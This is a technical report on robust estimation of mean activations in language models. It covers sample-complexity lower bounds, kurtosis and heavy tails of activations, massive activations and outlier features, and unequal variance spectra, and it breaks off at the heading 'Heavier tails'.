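Corruption is one reason for needing so many samples. Another is that total variation distance is a strict measure, since small errors in millions of matrix entries add up. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, point out that a comparably strict measure requires on the order of d² samples even when the data are clean.

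A less demanding goal is to estimate the variance in every direction to within, say, 10%. About d samples are enough, up to a constant factor. This remains true with a small fraction of outliers if computing time is unlimited, but the known efficient algorithms need about d² samples when that fraction is fixed.

### Evidence that efficient algorithms need more samples

The evidence that fast algorithms need this many samples covers a broad class called statistical query algorithms, but nobody has proved it for every fast algorithm. Statistical query algorithms have no access to individual samples. They can only obtain averages of functions over the whole distribution, accurate to within a stated tolerance. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart note that most standard techniques can work this way, including eigenvector methods, moment methods and local search.

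Their hard cases hide the relevant information in one direction. The corrupted data are exactly standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to it. Along the hidden direction, the inliers might have a smaller variance, with outliers spread just widely enough to make up the difference. The sample covariance then looks like that of a standard Gaussian, and a careful adversary can make some of the higher moments match too.

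An algorithm could compute moments of a high enough order to reveal the difference, but the number of moment entries grows as a power of d. It could also test directions one at a time, but in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the hidden one, so the data projected onto it are almost indistinguishable from a bell curve. The number of nearly perpendicular directions to check is exponential in a power of d.

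From such cases they prove that a statistical query algorithm that estimates the variance in every direction to within a factor of two must make either exponentially many queries or queries so precise that answering just one takes nearly d² samples. This holds even when the fraction of outliers is only on the order of 1/log d, and even when the adversary can only add outliers.

Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues found that even when the goal is only to estimate the mean, statistical query algorithms and algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data need about ε²d² samples to reach a fixed accuracy. They measured the error relative to the true standard deviation in each direction. At ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, ε²d² is about 168,000, while the requirement with unlimited computing time is of order d, or 4,096. Their own algorithm nearly matches the ε²d² bound and has an error of order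 √ε, but the exponent in its running time grows as the number of samples approaches the bound.

The number of extra samples needed depends strongly on ε, the share of outliers. When ε is below 1/√d, which is 1.6% in 4,096 dimensions, ε²d² is smaller than d and the extra requirement disappears. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues remark that standard estimators usually work well when ε is below this level.

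The experiments in later sections compare robust estimates with the inlier mean. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) considers a similar target, the mean of the sample before corruption. It gives low-degree evidence that matching this mean to within α is hard for efficient algorithms when they have far fewer than dε²/α⁴ samples. If the formula applies at n = 800 and the constant is near 1, α is about 0.5 in the running example. So an efficient estimator may be unable to match the target exactly in the worst case, but it could still remove most of a shift of 6.4.

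Lower bounds of this kind do not always hold for algorithms outside the class. For example, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues discuss the related problem of finding a sparse vector hidden in a random subspace. When the vector's entries are all −1, 0 or 1, a method based on integer lattices succeeds well beyond the predicted limit. The bounds are better evidence about the estimators in this report, which rely on averages, eigenvectors and reweighting.

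### Heavy tails without an adversary

The theory behind median of means and the Lee-Valiant estimator assumes only that the samples are independent and have finite covariance. Under these conditions, the plain mean is about as good as any other estimator on a typical dataset, with an error of about √(d/n) when the variance is 1 in every direction. It can be much less accurate on an occasional unlucky dataset.

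If the data is only assumed to have a finite covariance, the plain mean's error bound has to be about √(d/(βn)) for a failure probability of β. For Gaussian data, the bound is about √(d/n) + √(log(1/β)/n). With n = 800 samples, d = 4,096 dimensions and β = 1%, the bounds are about 23 and 2.3. Lugosi describes estimators that achieve the Gaussian bound, up to a constant, for any distribution with a finite covariance.

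The coordinate-wise median of means has a weaker guarantee. Lee and Valiant prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, its error is at most

√((60 + 24 log(1/β)) × V/n),

where V is the total variance over all directions. In the example the bound is 30 at β = 1%, which is worse than the plain mean's 23. At β = 0.1% it is 34, against 72 for the plain mean. The theorem therefore helps only an analyst who wants very high confidence, although the estimator may do much better than its bound.

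The theorem for the Lee-Valiant estimator itself aims at the best possible constant. It takes a failure probability β of at most 0.01 and an approximation parameter γ of at most 0.5, and gives an error of at most (1 + O(γ))√(V/n). It requires

n ≥ 710,000 γ^(−6.5) log³(20/β) and effective rank ≥ 16,000 γ^(−7) log²(20/β).

The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, so it can't exceed the dimension d. Even with the loosest settings, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.01, the theorem requires 28 billion samples and an effective rank of 118 million. No dataset of 4,096-dimensional activations can have an effective rank that high.

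The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial corruption. The 3.7 million samples it excludes are only 0.013% of 28 billion, and that share falls as n grows because the number excluded doesn't depend on n. An adversary who controls a fixed percentage of the data could place far more outliers than that. Anderson and Phillips tested a different version, which excludes a fixed share τ, so the theorem can't explain any resistance to outliers that version has.

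The two theories are linked. In one dimension, median of means tolerates outliers if the number of blocks k is more than twice the number of outliers. If k is proportional to εn, the average of a clean block has a typical error of σ√(k/n), which is the σ√ε rate again. Lee and Valiant also cite an efficient high-dimensional estimator by other researchers that handles both adversarial outliers and heavy tails, with the best possible rates up to constants.

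### How much depends on Gaussianity

Robust estimation can also work on non-Gaussian data. The σ√ε guarantee assumes only bounded variance and, like the Gaussian guarantee, does not depend on the dimension.

The best rates mostly require Gaussian or similarly light tails. If the covariance is known and the tails are sub-Gaussian, estimators can achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε), and no estimator can do better for sub-Gaussian data in general. If the data are exactly Gaussian, an error of order ε is possible, and efficient algorithms achieve this error when the adversary can only add outliers. Under strong contamination, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that statistical query algorithms would need more than polynomial time to improve substantially on ε√log(1/ε).

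The inliers don't have to be exactly Gaussian, even when the covariance is unknown. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for a broad class of sub-Gaussian data. The algorithm's error, relative to the true standard deviations, is about √t × ε^(1−1/t), where the analyst chooses the parameter t.

Published code is often less flexible than the theory. The detection threshold in the eigenvalue filter's public code assumes a variance of 1 in every direction and far more samples than dimensions. Dong and colleagues gave no constants for QUE's theoretical threshold, so Anderson and Phillips used the filter's threshold for QUE too.

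The filter's cutoff for removing samples is based on a Gaussian, so it can also go wrong on good data. Under a Gaussian, about one value in 1.7 million lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. If the tails fall off exponentially instead, about one in 1,200 does. A filter calibrated to the Gaussian would treat most of those values as outliers. A theorem with a different cutoff covers the same data, so the published code can fail on data that the underlying method can handle.

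### Samples with bounded norm

Anderson and colleagues mention another way to limit the sample size. They write that if every sample has length at most R, the number required is of order R²/ε², with no explicit dependence on d. They cite no theorem for this, but the part about sampling noise is easy to derive. The total variance can't exceed R², so the mean of n clean samples has a typical error of at most R/√n, which falls to ε at n = R²/ε². Anderson and Phillips similarly note that the mean of data in a ball of radius 1 can be accurate even when d is larger than n.

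Researchers can easily rescale activations to length 1, but this doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for the same accuracy, because it rescales the error too. Standard Gaussian samples in 4,096 dimensions have a length of about 64, so 64²/ε² equals d/ε². Dividing the data by 64 reduces the formula's sample size only because an error of 0.1 in the new units is an error of 6.4 in the old ones. Fewer samples are enough for the same error only if most of the variance lies in relatively few directions.

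The length limit also restricts the adversary if it applies to the outliers. Replacing a fraction ε of the samples then moves the plain mean by at most 2εR. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.2R, which is smaller than the 0.32R that the σ√ε rate gives when we know only that the variance is at most R². However, 0.2R can still be large compared with a steering vector, which is the difference between two class means.

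### Independent samples

All of these theorems assume that the clean samples are independent draws from one distribution. Activations from the same text break this assumption, because the tokens share a topic and a style, and each activation depends on the tokens before it.

Dependence between tokens reduces the information in a sample. Suppose a dataset has 800 texts of 100 tokens each, and activations from the same text have a correlation of 0.1 in every coordinate. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be for independent tokens, so the mean of the 80,000 tokens is about as precise as the mean of 7,300 independent ones.

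Dependence can also make good data look corrupted. A long text on an unusual subject may contribute hundreds of similar activations that form a tight cluster away from the others. A covariance method could wrongly flag that cluster as coordinated outliers. With median of means, randomly assigning tokens to blocks could spread a single bad text over every block.

The proofs for the covariance methods use independence only to show that the clean sample is probably stable. The guarantee still holds for dependent activations if they are stable, but the proofs no longer give a reason to expect that. A simple precaution is to average the activations over each text's tokens and treat each average as one sample, which reduces n to the number of texts. Steering datasets with one activation per question avoid the dependence between tokens, but if a single language model wrote the questions from the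 same instructions, they may still be more alike than independent samples would be.

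## Are activations Gaussian, or do they have heavy tails?

The strongest guarantees assume that, in every direction, extreme values among the inliers are no more frequent than under a Gaussian. In the most direct measurements, most layers were close to Gaussian across inputs and some had moderately heavy tails. The clearest departures are very large values that appear only on certain tokens. Some published statistics suggest much heavier tails, with values hundreds of times what a Gaussian would give, but many of these mostly reflect differences between coordinates, while the theorems concern variation across inputs.

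### Three ways to compute kurtosis

The usual measure of heavy tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power makes it sensitive to rare large deviations. Kurtosis equals 3 for any Gaussian and 6 for a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. Many papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian.

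A dataset of n activations is a table of n × d numbers, and researchers compute kurtosis over different parts of it:

- Pooled kurtosis treats all n × d entries as one list.
- Per-coordinate kurtosis uses the n values that a single coordinate takes across inputs.
- Projection kurtosis uses the n numbers that result from projecting every activation onto some direction.

The guarantees depend on how the samples are spread along each direction, so only per-coordinate and projection kurtosis are relevant to them. Pooled kurtosis also depends on how the coordinates differ from one another.

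Suppose one coordinate in every 100 is Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 1, and the others are standard normal. The pooled entries have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 25.75 and a fourth central moment of about 60,200, so their kurtosis is 60,200/25.75², or about 91. Yet every coordinate is Gaussian across inputs. If the coordinates are also independent, this dataset is the ideal case for the theorems.

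A small sample can hide heavy tails too. The kurtosis of n numbers can't exceed about n, and a few hundred activations probably won't include an extreme value that occurs once in 10,000 tokens.

### Measurements that may pool coordinates

Most measurements come from research on quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels, so if the largest entry sets the scale, one huge entry leaves very few for the others. Pooled statistics make sense here because the entries share a scale.

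*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) measured kurtosis in the 768-dimensional activations of BERT-base, an older language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether a sentence answers a question. On 64 validation examples, kurtosis rose from 9 at the embeddings to 73 at layer 4, 135 at layer 10 and 271 at layer 11. Kaliaperumal interprets this as evidence of extremely heavy tails, but doesn't specify which values went into the calculation. They can't have been one value per example for each coordinate, since 64 numbers have a kurtosis of at most 62. They might have been each coordinate's values over all tokens, or all the entries pooled.

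Another of Kaliaperumal's measurements makes pooling a plausible explanation. At layer 11, the largest 1% of coordinates, about eight of them, held 55% of the total squared magnitude, up from 15% at the embeddings. One constant coordinate holding all 55% would by itself produce a pooled kurtosis of about 230, while eight constant coordinates sharing it equally would produce about 30. A large part of the kurtosis of 271 could therefore come from a few coordinates that are always large.

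*Learning from Students* (2024) fits Student's t-distribution to activations. This distribution looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as a parameter ν gets smaller. The paper reports an average ν of 5.9 for the language model OPT-1B, 6.8 for BLOOM-560M and 4.5 for BLOOM-7B. The t-distribution fitted better than a Gaussian in all three. For ν above 4, its excess kurtosis is 6/(ν − 4), which is about 3 at ν = 5.9 and 12 at ν = 4.5. At ν = 4 or below, the excess kurtosis is infinite.

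*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Llama-3-8B on C4, a collection of web text. Activations entering the attention and MLP blocks, the two main parts of each layer, looked roughly Gaussian, and those inside the blocks looked more like a Laplace distribution. The paper notes that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a generalised Laplace distribution, but that real weights and activations are not independent.

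Both papers appear to describe all of a layer's entries pooled together. If so, differences in variance between coordinates could explain the fits, even if no coordinate has heavy tails across inputs. For example, if every coordinate is Gaussian with mean zero and the variances follow an exponential distribution, the pooled entries follow a Laplace distribution exactly. If the reciprocals of the variances instead follow a gamma distribution, the pooled entries follow a Student's t.

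Pooled kurtosis can also change a lot during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tracked the kurtosis of whole activation arrays while training Qwen3-1.7B and GLA-1.3B, which use different attention mechanisms, and found that it fluctuated erratically in both models.

### Measurements across inputs

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) computed the kurtosis of each coordinate across tokens to check whether a formula that assumes Gaussian projections would hold on real activations. Its most detailed results are for ESM3, a model trained on protein sequences. Excess kurtosis was about zero in layer 8 and 1.11 in layer 29. The tails were heaviest in layers 17 to 31, where excess kurtosis peaked at about 1.4. Earlier and later layers were nearly Gaussian.

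They also projected activations onto 5,000 random directions. The largest of 100,000 Gaussian values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. For the median direction in layer 29, the largest projection was 8.0 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian would produce a value that large less than once in a quadrillion draws, so an eigenvalue filter with a Gaussian cutoff would discard such a token even though nothing is wrong with it. An excess kurtosis of 1.11 is still small enough for the guarantee based on bounded fourth moments, if a similar bound holds in every direction.

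Simon and colleagues studied 454 combinations of model and layer across language, vision, protein and genomic models. They report that their Gaussian formula is accurate when excess kurtosis is below about 0.3, which was true of most of the combinations. This is the best evidence that coordinates are usually close to Gaussian across inputs. However, the text models in the study, from the GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT families, all have well under a billion parameters, and larger language models may differ.

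One exception was the protein model ESM2-650M, whose first two layers had excess kurtosis above 3. Simon and colleagues suggest this is because its embedding layer looks up a fixed vector for each vocabulary token, so activations there can take only a limited set of values.

### Why random projections look Gaussian

A projection onto a random direction is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, and in high dimensions such sums tend to look Gaussian even when the coordinates don't. Simon and colleagues derive a version of this result. A random direction w can be generated by dividing a vector of d independent standard normal numbers by its length, which is close to √d. The dot product of the undivided vector with any fixed vector v is exactly Gaussian, with variance equal to the squared length of v. Dividing by the length makes the projection of v onto w very nearly Gaussian, with that variance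 divided by d.

In a dataset, the direction stays fixed while the samples vary. For most directions, the projection of a sample at distance r from the mean is roughly like a draw from a bell curve of width r/√d. If all the samples are about the same distance from the mean, as in the thin shell described earlier, their projections form a single bell curve.

If the distances vary, the projections are a mixture of bell curves of different widths, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The mixture's excess kurtosis is about 3 Var(r²) / (E[r²])², where r is the distance. An excess kurtosis of 1.11 would require the standard deviation of r² to be about 61% of its mean, compared with 2% for a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions.

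The heavy tails in ESM3 may well arise because tokens vary in their distance from the mean. Simon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the kurtosis of coordinates and the kurtosis of random projections. Some tokens therefore seem to be far from the mean in many coordinates at once, since extreme values that were unrelated across coordinates would mostly average out in a random projection. The Lee-Valiant estimator would discard those tokens first, which does little harm if they lie evenly around the mean but biases the estimate if they share a direction.

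The argument also fails when a few directions hold nearly all the variance. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, Simon and colleagues found that 4 of 4,096 principal axes held 99% of the variance. A random projection of these activations is roughly a weighted sum of four numbers, so it may not look Gaussian.

Even when the argument holds, it applies only to typical directions. The cluster of outliers in the running example lies 64 units from the mean, but when projected onto a random direction it is only about 64/√4,096 = 1 unit away, well within the normal range. Eigenvalue filtering uses the direction of largest variance, so near-Gaussian random projections are weak evidence that a Gaussian cutoff will work there.

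### Outlier features and massive activations

An outlier feature is a coordinate whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates. The name is confusing here because a sample with a large value in that coordinate may still be an inlier.

In some models, the large value is nearly the same for every token. Simon and colleagues measure this with γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the combined standard deviation of all the coordinates. γ is below 1 in GPT-2, about 8 in layer 24 of ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that many language models have coordinates in their last layer that take extreme values on most inputs. These coordinates generally make the model predict common words.

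Massive activations are large values in a few coordinates that appear only at particular token positions, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition that requires the value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. At the affected position, the value hardly changes between texts. The paper found that the three largest coordinates at this position stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. The choice of coordinates seems to be an accident of training, because three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had no top-three coordinates in common.

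The position of the large activations is less predictable in vision models, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) studies patches with unusually long activation vectors, which tend to occur in uniform backgrounds. It traces these patches to fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Editing the neurons' values can move the large activations to any chosen patch. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, by about 20%. The model therefore uses the large values, and a robust estimator that discards them loses good data.

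### How training produces them

Many researchers connect massive activations with attention sinks. In an attention layer, each token distributes weights over other tokens, and the softmax function makes these weights add up to one. According to a common explanation, described in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the weights must add up to one even when no other token is relevant, so the weight collects on an uninformative token such as the first. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also traces outliers to softmax, and finds that outliers are unnecessary when a model has an explicit way to scale attention according to context.

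A model can have a substantial attention sink without activations in the thousands. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1, at various points in the attention layer. A gate on the values that attention combines cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention, down from 47%.

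Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, looked to the weights for the cause of extreme activations. A trained Qwen2.5-0.5B model produced values above 1,000 even when its input was random noise, while an untrained copy given real text stayed below 10. They also worked through one case in a vision model. An MLP multiplies its input by two weight matrices, with a nonlinear function in between. Here the input lined up with the direction that the first matrix amplifies most, and the first matrix's output lined up with a row of the second. The product of the three resulting factors is 18.2 × 9.2 × 5.6, or about 938. Including the nonlinear function gives 884, close to the actual activation of 880.

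Optimizers help explain why the large values fall on single coordinates. The widely used optimizer Adam and its variant AdamW divide each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a small but persistent gradient can produce a large update. Because this rescaling happens separately for each weight, it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients in Pythia-410m were far too weak to maintain the large coordinates against weight decay, but the rescaled gradients were strong enough. When they varied the strength of weight decay in a smaller model, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that strength.

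More training may make outliers larger. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) found larger outliers in SigLIP than in CLIP, and the largest in SigLIP2, the most extensively trained of these three image models. In layer 9 of SigLIP2, three components of the weight matrix accounted for 99% of the largest activation, compared with 19% in CLIP. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

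### Constant and occasional large values

A large value matters much less for estimating a mean if it is constant. If a coordinate equals 1,000 on every input, its sample mean is exactly 1,000 and its variance is zero. It also cancels out of a steering vector computed as the difference between two means.

Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is 10, its variance is 9,900 and its kurtosis is 98. With 800 sampled tokens, its sample mean has a typical error of √(9,900/800), or about 3.5. With the same number of tokens, the combined sampling error of 4,096 standard normal coordinates is about 2.3.

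Robust estimators can make the error larger. An eigenvalue filter would treat the variance of 9,900 as a sign of corruption and remove the eight or so tokens with the large value. The estimate for that coordinate would fall from about 10 to 0, a larger error than the 6.4 caused by the adversarial cluster in the running example. Estimators that discard the most distant samples would do the same.

This bias cancels in a steering vector if the large value is equally common in both sets of examples and the estimator removes it from both. Removing it would then also reduce the noise. If the value is more common in one set, removing it also removes a real difference between the sets.

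The choice of tokens often determines whether activations look heavy-tailed. Panickssery and colleagues record activations at the answer letter, so their averages exclude the massive activations on the first token. Averaging over every token in a text includes them. A value of 1,000 on the first token adds 20 to the average of a 50-token text but only 5 to that of a 200-token text, so a nearly constant value makes the average depend on text length. Leaving out the first token avoids this.

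Constant values can still distort some calculations. When activations are rescaled to length 1, a constant value of 1,000 takes up almost all of the length, and other coordinates with a combined length of 64 shrink to about 6% of it. Subtracting a common centre first solves this problem. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median as the centre by default, because it worked better than the mean on certain models. Real outlier features also vary slightly. A coordinate with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, which makes the variances unequal across coordinates even if this one is perfectly Gaussian.

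### Rotating activations

Quantization researchers often rotate activations to spread each large value over all the coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation turns a single value of 1,000 into values of around 16 in every coordinate. *KurTail*, by Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, chooses the rotation that minimises kurtosis before converting the model to 4 bits.

Rotation alone may not be enough to shrink the largest values. *SmoothRot* (2025) rescales individual coordinates before rotating. This reduces values that often exceed 1,000 to below 0.5, which is more than 30 times smaller than with an earlier method that only rotates.

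Rotating the activations rotates the eigenvalue filter's estimate in the same way, as it does for the sample mean and geometric median. This may not be true of estimators that treat each coordinate separately.

Rotation also affects constant and occasional values differently. If the value of 1,000 is constant, each rotated coordinate is a bell curve with a shifted centre, and its kurtosis across inputs is still 3. If the value appears on only 1% of tokens, rotation shifts those tokens by about 16 in a typical coordinate, which raises that coordinate's kurtosis across inputs to about 50. A rotation can therefore lower pooled kurtosis while spreading heavy tails to coordinates that didn't have them.

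### Models without extreme values

Several groups have trained models that avoid extreme activations. Liang and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective proportional to the average of (|a|/3)⁴ over all activations a, which in effect penalizes the pooled fourth moment. The term being averaged is about 0.01 for an ordinary value of 1 and 10,000 for a value of 30. The penalty kept the largest activation at or below 20 in GPT-2-style models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it improved language modelling in the 1.6-billion-parameter version.

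Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with three changes to the training method. They replaced the Adam optimizer with Muon, which doesn't favour the coordinate axes. They also used a normalisation step with one scale for all coordinates and added a learned projection after the embeddings. Their histograms of activations at layer 20 show that changing the optimizer alone did not remove the outliers.

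Qiu and colleagues got their best results by placing a separate gate on the output of each attention head. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model predicted text slightly better.

| Method | Model | Measure | Standard model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large activations (Liang and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL, 1.6 billion parameters | Largest activation during training | 32,889 | 19 |
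| Outlier-safe pre-training (Park and colleagues) | 1.4 billion parameters | Excess kurtosis | 1,818.56 | 0.04 |
| Gated attention (Qiu and colleagues) | 15 billion parameters | Largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers | 1,053 | 94 |

Other designs have had similar effects. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which some activations had kurtosis orders of magnitude lower, with no loss of performance. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers to rescale their activations. In its 24-billion-parameter model with a gate that does the rescaling directly, activations stayed small throughout training.

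*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested ways to suppress outliers, starting from small models in which a single coordinate dominated many of the layers. Excess kurtosis was 81 at 160 million parameters. Normalising attention's query and key vectors suppressed the outlier, but giving the model a separate protected channel for its output did not. In the 290-million-parameter version, a smaller outlier reappeared in that channel, in the same coordinate and mostly on the first token.

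For mean estimation, the near-zero kurtosis that Park and colleagues report is stronger evidence against heavy tails than a low maximum, because a largest activation of 19 is compatible with tails much heavier than a Gaussian's. Even if their kurtosis of 0.04 pools all coordinates, heavy tails and unequal variances would both raise it when the coordinates have similar means. Both effects should therefore be small, unless some coordinates have unusually light tails that offset them.

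## How unequal are the variances of activations in different directions?

In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction holds most of the variance. A few tokens with very large activations often cause this, and excluding them can make the variances far more equal. Some robust estimators have guarantees for unequal variances that replace the dimension d with a smaller number, the effective rank. However, a low effective rank doesn't always mean the estimate is accurate.

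### Two meanings of anisotropy

Researchers use the word "anisotropy" for two properties. One is a large shared mean, which makes activations point in roughly the same direction from the origin. The other is an unequal covariance spectrum, meaning that activations vary much more around their mean in some directions than in others. Subtracting the mean removes the shared direction but leaves the spectrum unchanged.

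Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, traces the topic to a 2019 finding that language models' word representations lie in a narrow cone. By 2021, other researchers attributed much of this effect to a few "rogue" coordinates and found that representations are more evenly spread within clusters. A narrow cone is mainly evidence of a shared mean, because two vectors with a large common component have a high cosine similarity however they vary around it.

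*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) studied models that turn a sentence into a single vector of length 1, and measured the mean of those vectors over 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. In the five models it examined most closely, the mean's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. The average cosine similarity between two random sentences is the square of that length, so it ranged from 0.04 to 0.72. The mean hardly changed between languages or prompts.

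Removing each vector's component along the mean direction and rescaling the result to length 1 clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened it in none. The benefit for a typical model is probably smaller than these results suggest, because models with large means were added to the sample after such models were found to gain the most.

Mean estimators don't need this correction. If we add the same vector to every activation, the sample mean, the geometric median and the eigenvalue filter's estimate all move by that vector, and their errors stay the same. The shared mean does matter if a researcher rescales activations to length 1 before centring them, or computes their spectrum without centring them.

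*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dominant direction of uncentred activations in Qwen3-0.6B had a cosine similarity near 0.99 with the mean. But in the five embedding models, the cosine between the mean and the direction of largest variance around it was 0.03 to 0.51. A dominant direction in uncentred data is therefore weak evidence of unequal variances, because it may just reflect the mean.

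### Spectra of language models

Centring does not remove a large value that appears only on some tokens. The previous section's example was a coordinate that equals 1,000 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have variance 1, this one accounts for 71% of the total variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured centred spectra in the middle layers of ten language models. The direction of largest variance accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the total variance. The table shows how leaving out the first token of each text affected the results for five of the models. The effective rank is one divided by the share of variance in the direction where it is largest.

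| Model | Largest direction's share, all tokens | Share without the first token | Effective rank without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 1.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1.0 |

Dropping the first token doesn't always work, because massive activations can occur elsewhere. In Gemma, dropping the tokenizer's special tokens as well lowered the share to 15%. Llama normally receives a special token at the start of each text. When Delisle and Tan ran it without that token, the largest direction still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position.

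Filtering activations by length is more general. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, 0.8% of activations, about one token in each 128-token text, were more than five times as long as the median. Removing them cut the largest share of variance in any one direction from 99.7% to 2.9%. Nearly all the inequality came from good samples that a distance-based estimator would discard first.

Text length also matters, because first tokens make up a larger share of short texts. In Pythia-160M, the highest-variance direction accounted for 88% of the variance with 128-token texts and 33% when Delisle and Tan packed texts into 2,049-token blocks. Differences in text length may explain why Quemy found no such concentration in any layer of Pythia-70m, while Delisle and Tan found it in a version of the same model.

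The concentration of variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, the top direction's share of the variance rose from 5% at the embeddings to 93% in layers 3 to 5, then fell to 45% at layer 10 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it stayed near 5% at every layer, so training produces the concentration. Quemy found a similar pattern in three Qwen models, where one direction dominated the middle layer but not the last. In GPT-2, however, one or two directions dominated the last layer.

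### Different measures of effective dimension

Papers can report very different effective dimensions for similar data because they use different formulas. Quemy uses the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure based on entropy, which depends on how equal the standard deviations are across directions. Both measures equal d, the number of dimensions, when every direction has the same variance.

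A spectrum with 4,095 directions of variance 1 and one direction of variance 400 has a total variance of 4,495, so its effective rank is 4,495/400, or about 11. Its participation ratio is about 123, and the entropy measure gives about 4,060. The entropy measure is so high because it mostly reflects the thousands of equal directions, while the effective rank depends heavily on the largest variance.

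After excluding activations with extreme lengths, Wang and colleagues found that the entropy measure was about 90% of d for the activations passed between layers in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and about 60% of d for the outputs of attention blocks. The 90% figure is compatible with the effective rank of 35 in the table, and only the effective rank appears in the theorems.

Even without the extreme tokens, variances are far from equal. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) rescaled activations to length 1, which limits the influence of extreme tokens, and pooled the activations from all layers of each model. In six models with up to 32 billion parameters, 30 directions out of roughly 5,000 accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance.

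### A guarantee without the dimension

Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, prove a guarantee for Gaussian inliers with any covariance. Under strong contamination, and with ε below some constant, their estimator's error is at most a constant times

√λ × (√(r/n) + √(log(1/β)/n) + ε)

with probability at least 1 − β. Here λ is the largest variance in any direction and r is the effective rank.

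The factor √λ is the standard deviation in the most variable direction. Since rλ is the total variance V, the first term equals √(V/n), the usual sampling error of a mean. The second term allows for unlucky samples and grows with the required confidence. The third term is the error an adversary can cause by corrupting the data. This error is about ε standard deviations, so it is largest in the most variable direction.

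When every variance is 1, r equals d and the bound has the familiar terms √(d/n) and ε. The theorem requires no minimum sample size. No estimator can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

Computing this estimator takes time exponential in d. For a given direction, it projects the data onto many randomly perturbed versions of that direction, takes the median of each projection, and averages the medians. It then searches for the point that best matches these averages across all directions.

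*All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm that comes close if the analyst knows the covariance Σ. The algorithm starts from the geometric median and repeatedly reweights the samples. In each round, it chooses weights that minimize the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance minus Σ, then moves the estimate to the weighted mean. Subtracting Σ keeps the algorithm from treating a direction's naturally high variance as a sign of corruption.

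Their bound has the same sampling term, with ε√log(1/ε) in place of ε. Evidence described in an earlier section suggests that efficient algorithms can't avoid the extra factor. When the covariance is unknown and unequal, as is normally the case for people analyzing activations, their guarantee weakens to √(d/n) + √ε for data whose largest variance is bounded, so the error depends on the dimension again.

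### Heavier tails

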